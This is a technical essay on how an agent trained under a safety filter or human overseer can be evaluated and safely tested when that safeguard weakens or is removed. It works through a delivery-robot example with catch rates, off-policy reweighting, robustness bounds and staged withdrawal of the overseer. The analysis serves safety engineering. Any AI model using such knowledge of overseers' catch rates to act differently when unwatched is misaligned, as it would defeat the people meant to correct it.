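In a proof published in October 2025, Oh and colleagues showed that a policy trained behind a perfect filter loses nothing in the long run if the same filter stays on. This is a reason to keep the filter on permanently, but the proof also requires that every training run start in a state from which the agent can stay safe, and that the filter, the rewards and the environment's responses not change over time. Engineers can reuse one filter for many tasks, but only while the robot's dynamics and the list of forbidden states stay the same. A heavier robot would need a new filter, and values learned behind the old one could then be out of date.

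Real filters are usually approximations. Oh and colleagues tested two of them on a simulated car. One simulated each proposed action followed by an emergency manoeuvre, and let the action through only if the car could still come to rest safely. It allowed no violations in either of two tasks. The other relied on a learned estimate of each state's safety and allowed some violations, though fewer than occurred with methods trained without a filter.

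The second filter is itself a value function, so it can have the same weaknesses as the estimates it protects. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) describes how this happens when the training data come only from a cautious policy. A robot learning to handle a bag safely may never grasp it. Its safety critic, trained on hardly any grasps, must then evaluate a deployed policy whose task is to grasp the bag. The *FAITH* paper applies Oh and colleagues' theorem to a learned filter of this kind, but warns that the theorem doesn't guarantee the safety of the deployed robot.

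A filter also works better with a policy that has trained with it. *Turning Safety into Competence*, published in September 2026, describes two touchdown games between four-legged robots. In the symmetric game, both robots race for a line, and in the other game, one attacks while the other defends. A robot loses at once if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. The researchers trained some robots with a filter and others by four standard methods without one, then tested the second group both with and without the filter. The table shows the percentage of games each won.

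| Training method | Symmetric, no filter | Symmetric, filter added | Attack and defence, no filter | Attack and defence, filter added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run ends at a violation | 56.0 | 51.3 | 68.1 | 46.0 |
| Fixed penalty for violations | 52.8 | 53.5 | 51.4 | 41.6 |
| Violation budget | 37.6 | 40.5 | 22.3 | 30.6 |
| Violation budget with adaptive penalty | 37.2 | 44.6 | 63.0 | 49.5 |

Robots trained with the filter won 76.5% of symmetric games and 77.5% of attack-and-defence games. For robots trained without it, adding a filter after training made them safer in the symmetric game and changed their win rates little. In the attack-and-defence game, it lowered win rates by 10 to 22 points in three of the four groups. The researchers attribute this drop to the filter frequently overriding the robots' actions, a common problem when policies haven't trained with their filter. Even the robots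 trained with the filter broke a safety rule in at least 10% of games.

A permanent filter is a good choice if the operator can keep it. If the filter might be removed, distilling it into the policy or penalising the filter's interventions can prepare the agent to act without it, but neither makes the old value estimates correct.

### Modelling the safeguard separately

An engineer who expects the safeguard to change can estimate the ingredients of a value instead of the total. For the delivery robot that always drives on, let h be the hazard rate, c the catch rate, D the penalty for a crash and S the penalty for a stop. The short route is then worth

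**V(c) = 10 − h × [(1 − c)D + cS]**

With the usual figures, this is −10 + 19.8c. When the overseer's catch rate changes, the engineer updates c and keeps everything else. This requires a log of both proposed and executed actions, because otherwise a stop by the overseer looks the same as a stop by the robot.

The average harm per crash, D, is the hardest ingredient to estimate. Under the 95% overseer, 1,000 short trips give about 200 hazards, which is enough to estimate the hazard rate and the catch rate with standard errors of about 1.3 and 1.5 percentage points. But only 10 of those hazards end in a crash. If the harm per crash has a standard deviation of 100, the average of 10 crashes has a standard error of 32. The estimate for the route without an overseer is then −10 with a standard error of about 6.5, and nearly all of that uncertainty comes from D.

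An overseer that stops 99.9% of crashes would let through 10 in about 50,000 trips. A perfect overseer would let through none, so the engineer couldn't estimate D, the loss from a crash, and would know only that the unwatched route is worth 10 − 0.2D. Crash tests or repair bills from another site might supply D. A rough figure may be enough, since the long route is better whenever D is more than 20.

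The crashes in the log may also be unrepresentative. Suppose the overseer reliably spots tall obstacles, which carry a penalty of 100 if hit, and misses only low ones, which carry a penalty of 15. The engineer sees ten crashes with a penalty of 15 each and values the unwatched route at 10 − 0.2 × 15 = 7, which is better than the long route. Its true value is about −9. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the general point that, without knowing how the actions in a log came about, it can be impossible to determine the best policy from any number of samples. Recording what the overseer saw would help. Letting a few randomly chosen hazards through would also help, but would cause crashes.

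Sometimes the robot can't be sure which regime it is in. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) treats a shift as a change to one part of a causal model and has the agent keep updating a probability for each possible regime. If the robot believes with probability b that the 95% overseer is at the desk, the short route is worth 8.81b − 10(1 − b), which exceeds 6 only if b is above about 85%. Plotted against b, the best achievable value is flat at 6 until that point, then rises in a straight line. The paper proves that the best value also forms an upward-bending curve of straight segments in longer problems with a fixed number of steps, so existing planning methods still work.

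To cover the behavioural channel too, the engineer needs h under the new regime. Old records contain it only if the overseer has sometimes been away and staff knew it. As with McKay and Wolf's policy shocks, the engineer can measure how staff respond to the change without building a full model of the staff.

### Giving the regime to the value function

A less explicit approach is to train under several regimes and give the value function the catch rate as an input. Two regimes are enough at the depot, where the value is linear in the catch rate c, but their catch rates have to be far apart. With 1,000 short trips at 95% and 1,000 at 80%, extending the line to a catch rate of zero gives an estimate of −10 with a standard error of about 4. With regimes of 95% and 93%, the standard error is about 23, too large for the estimate to be useful.

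A similar method exists for limits on how much harm an agent may cause. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Constraint-Conditioned Policy Optimization for Versatile Safe Reinforcement Learning*, train an agent under a few such limits and estimate its values under others. They assume that the action value splits into two lists of numbers,

Q(s, a | ε) = ψ(s, a) · z(ε)

where ε is the limit, ψ depends only on the state and action, z depends only on the limit, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding them up. The depot's formula has this form, with ψ = (−10, 19.8) and z = (1, c). Yao and colleagues prove a bound on the error that shrinks as they train under more limits. The bound covers only limits inside the trained range, and it assumes that z is close to a polynomial.

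Results vary outside that range. *Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) tested a simple imitation method that takes the limit as an input. The method adapted somewhat to limits within the range of its data. When the limit exceeded the highest cost in the data, the method's actual cost rose sharply on one task and its reward fell on others. The paper's main method stayed safe even at those limits, so extrapolation can work, but an engineer would have to test it.

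The input can carry much more information than a single number. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) gives a safety value function an image of what to avoid. When the image changes, a robot arm sweeping clutter off a table can sweep objects into an area it previously kept them out of, while avoiding another. During training, any image in the data can serve as the thing to avoid.

All three methods give the agent information about what it must respect but not about how likely somebody else is to step in, so they are only indirect evidence about changes of oversight. Using them for such changes would also require somebody to supply the true catch rate, which a company may not know after cutting its reviewers' hours.

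### What an adaptable agent must have learned

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove that an agent that makes near-best decisions under a large enough set of shifts must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment. A causal model describes which variables affect which others, so it can be used to predict what happens when somebody forces one of them to change. The less reward the agent loses through imperfect decisions (its regret), the more accurate the model must be. They also prove the converse, that an approximate causal model is enough for near-best decisions.

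The proof recovers the model from the agent's decisions, by finding the shifts at which those decisions switch. Suppose the delivery robot knows the catch rate and always picks the better route. It switches from the long route to the short one at 80.8%. An observer who knows the rewards but not the hazard rate can then solve

10 − h × (0.192 × 100 + 0.808 × 1) = 6

and find that h is 0.2. The robot's choices therefore contain the hazard rate, whether or not any part of its program stores that number explicitly.

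The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- The agent's decision doesn't change the parts of the environment that determine its reward. A diagnosis meets this condition, but most reinforcement learning doesn't. The depot meets it only if the hazard and the overseer's attention are settled before the robot chooses a route.
- The best decision depends on the environment, so that no single choice is right everywhere.
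- The agent copes with shifts in every relevant variable, and with random mixtures of those shifts.
- The observer knows the reward function.
- The environment isn't one of a few finely balanced exceptions.

The agent may know which shift has occurred. This makes the result stronger, because an agent that copes without being told would also cope if told.

Later work relaxes some of these conditions. According to *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026), Ceriscioli and Mohan extended the result in 2025 to sequences of decisions in which actions do affect the environment. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) proves related results for agents that do well on average instead of in every case, and that sometimes choose at random. Planning ahead also matters, because an agent that only has to optimise its immediate reward can be optimal without learning how its actions change the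 environment (*General agents contain world models*, 2025).

The theorem establishes what a successful agent must know, but not that training across regimes will produce such an agent. Richens and Everitt point out that an agent can't learn a causal model that its training data leave undetermined. Nayebi also notes that no theorem of this kind can guarantee that an agent will make distinctions its tasks never test. Suppose the delivery robot trains at catch rates between 90% and 100%. The short route is best throughout that range, so a robot that always takes it makes perfect decisions in every training regime without knowing anything about hazards. Training would test its knowledge of hazards only if the long route were better in some regimes.

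### Reweighting the old data

Off-policy evaluation estimates how well a new policy would do, using data collected under an old one. The basic method, importance sampling, gives more weight to the recorded runs that the new policy would have made more often. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, give the formula, which for a single run is

**estimate = [π_new(a₀|s₀) / π_old(a₀|s₀)] × [π_new(a₁|s₁) / π_old(a₁|s₁)] × … × return**

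Each step has one ratio, and averaging over all recorded runs gives the new policy's value. When a safeguard changes, both policies have to describe executed actions.

At the hazard, the robot and its 95% overseer together drive on 5% of the time. Without the overseer, the robot always drives on. A crash therefore gets a weight of 1/0.05 = 20, a stop gets a weight of 0, and a trip without a hazard keeps its weight of 1. From the usual 1,000 trips, the estimate is

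(800 × 10 + 10 × 20 × −90 + 190 × 0) / 1,000 = −10

This estimate is exactly right, but in practice the number of crashes would vary, giving a standard error of about 5.7. The method also assumes that the overseer's misses are random. If the overseer misses only low obstacles, the reweighted crashes are as unrepresentative as the original ones.

The formula fails if the old regime never allowed an action that the new one will take. Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2023) explain in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap* that the weight is then infinite. The failure can go unnoticed because no run in the log has that weight. Under a perfect overseer, the 800 uneventful trips keep a weight of 1 and the 200 stops get a weight of 0. The estimate is 8, so the robot would take the short route, and the calculation would not show the engineer that every crash was missing.

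Long runs make the weights vary widely, even when the old regime allowed everything. A trip with two missed hazards gets a weight of 400, and one with three gets 8,000. In an example by Rawat, the variance of the weights is 2.8 after 4 steps, 256 after 16 and 5.8 billion after 64. When Rawat estimated the variance from 100,000 simulated runs, it came out lower for 64 steps than for 32, which is impossible, because the runs that add most to the variance were too rare to appear in the sample.

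Better methods estimate values or reweight individual states instead of multiplying ratios along the whole run. Jiang and Xie explain that these methods need only the states and actions that the new policy would visit to appear somewhere in the data. This requirement is much weaker, but data collected under a perfect overseer still doesn't meet it.

An engineer can also estimate the effect of a smaller change. *DOLCE* (2025) describes methods that replace the intended change with one close enough to the old policy for the data to cover. At a catch rate of 90%, a crash gets a weight of only 2, and the estimate is 7.82 with a standard error of 0.6. That is about a tenth of the standard error for full removal, but the engineer still doesn't know what happens when the overseer leaves.

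### Bounds instead of a single number

Data that can't determine a value may still limit its range. Khan and colleagues split the value into a part the old data cover and a part they don't, then bound the second part. The simplest bound, which goes back to the economist Charles Manski, needs only the best and worst possible outcomes. Under the perfect overseer, the 80% of trips without a hazard contribute 8. If a crash lowers a trip's value by between 0 and 500, the other 20% contribute between −98 and 2, so the unwatched route is worth between −90 and 10. This range doesn't settle the choice of route, but if the company is sure that a crash lowers the value by at least 30, the upper end falls to 4 and the robot should take the long route.

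Khan and colleagues get tighter bounds by assuming that similar cases have similar outcomes. Suppose a crash at 1 metre per second has a penalty of 10, and each extra metre per second adds at most 30. A crash at 3 metres per second then has a penalty of at most 70, even if the log contains no crashes at that speed. The assumption is risky near the edge of what a filter allows, because a robot that stops a centimetre from a wall is in nearly the same position as one that hits it, but the outcomes are very different.

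A different approach bounds how much the environment could change. Bennett, Kallus and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Evaluation in Robust Markov Decision Processes*, let the probability of each next state rise or fall by at most a factor Λ, which the analyst chooses:

1/Λ ≤ new probability / old probability ≤ Λ

They then find the worst and best values that any such change could produce. With Λ = 2, the worst case at each step is half the ordinary average plus half the average of the worst third of outcomes. At the hazard under the 95% overseer, the ordinary average is −5.95 and the worst third averages −15.85, so the worst case is −10.9. The short route is then worth at least 7.82, the same as under a 90% overseer. If the hazard rate may also double, the minimum falls to 5.64, and the long route could be better.

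Choosing Λ is hard because it requires estimating how much the safeguard might weaken. The bounds also don't cover outcomes that never occurred. Under a perfect overseer, the old probability of a crash is zero, and any multiple of zero is zero. The worst case therefore stays at 9.80 if only the overseer can change, even with Λ at 1,000.

Other definitions of a plausible change do allow new outcomes, but then the agent has no experience of what to do after them. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Data Collection* (2024) calls this the "curse of support shift". It gives an example in which every learning algorithm fails, because the worst case leads to a bad state that the agent never reaches in training.

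### Withdrawing the safeguard in stages

Partly withdrawing a safeguard can supply some of the missing evidence. Carr and colleagues' grid-world agents learned to behave safely while their shield faded out. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) reports a worse outcome for one version of its agents, which blend a safe policy with one that is still learning. That version reduced the safe policy's share on a fixed schedule. As the share fell, violations became frequent, and the data they produced were too uninformative for the agent to learn from. That is a reason to base the start of each new stage on results rather than on a fixed schedule.

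At the depot, a test could start with a robot that has learned to brake. Suppose the log of its proposals suggests that it fails to brake at 1 hazard in 100. Without an overseer, it should then crash on 0.2% of short trips, and the route should be worth 9.60. The engineers write these predictions down and freeze the policy, because an agent that keeps learning can forget what was dangerous. For each trip they record:

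- whether the overseer was on duty, which they decide at random
- the stored value estimate at the depot and at any hazard
- the proposed and executed actions, and who stopped the robot
- the cost of any crash, and the total return
- signs of changed behaviour, such as pallets left on the route

The error due to the overseer's absence is the extra gap between prediction and return on unwatched trips, compared with watched ones.

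In the first stage, the overseer stays but waits until the last moment when stopping the robot would still work. This shows whether the robot would have braked by itself. In later stages, the overseer is absent from a random 10% of trips, then half, then all of them.

Removing the overseer from a few trips is more informative than lowering the catch rate slightly on every trip, though the latter may look more cautious. With the original robot, which always drives on, the engineers would need about 2,400 trips under each regime for an 80% chance of detecting the effect of a drop in the catch rate from 95% to 90%, with about 47 crashes under the laxer regime. For the same chance of detecting the effect of full removal, they would need about 40 trips under each regime, with about 8 crashes.

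The number of trips needed to clear the braking robot depends on how bad a crash is. With a penalty of 100, the short route is still better if the robot crashes on fewer than 3.8% of trips. The table shows how many unwatched trips it takes to rule out a higher rate with 95% confidence.

| Penalty for a crash | Highest tolerable crash rate | Trips needed with no crashes | Trips needed with one crash |
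|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 26 | 80 | 120 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 263 | 790 | 1,250 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 2,631 | 7,900 | 12,500 |

In every row, a robot exactly at the limit would crash about three times during the shorter test. That may be acceptable if the crashes dent parcels, but not if they injure people. For severe harms, the engineers should rely on late stops and dummy obstacles instead. Placing a dummy obstacle on every trip also cuts the number of trips needed by a factor of five, as long as the robot treats the dummies like real hazards.

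The engineers will want to look at the results after every trip, but repeating an ordinary significance test each time would produce too many false alarms. The statistician Abraham Wald devised a test for this situation in the 1940s. It compares how well two crash rates explain the results so far, here the predicted 0.2% and the intolerable 3.8%. With about a 5% chance of error in either direction, the rules are roughly as follows:

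- Move to the next stage after 80 trips without a crash. Each crash adds about 80 trips to this requirement.
- Bring the overseer back if the first trip ends in a crash, if there are two crashes within 81 trips, or if there are three within 162.

The overseer should also return after any single crash that is worse than the predicted worst case, or that happens in a way nobody had listed. Either would mean that the model lacks something important, which a count of crashes can't measure.

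This design measures the mechanical channel well but the behavioural one badly, because staff can't adapt to a regime that changes from trip to trip. To see how they adapt, the company would have to remove the overseer for whole weeks and announce it. Detecting a fall in hazards from 20% to 10% takes at least 200 trips under each regime, which may be more than the crash test needs. Variation in conditions from week to week would raise that number. Even then, staff who expect the overseer back may not adapt fully.
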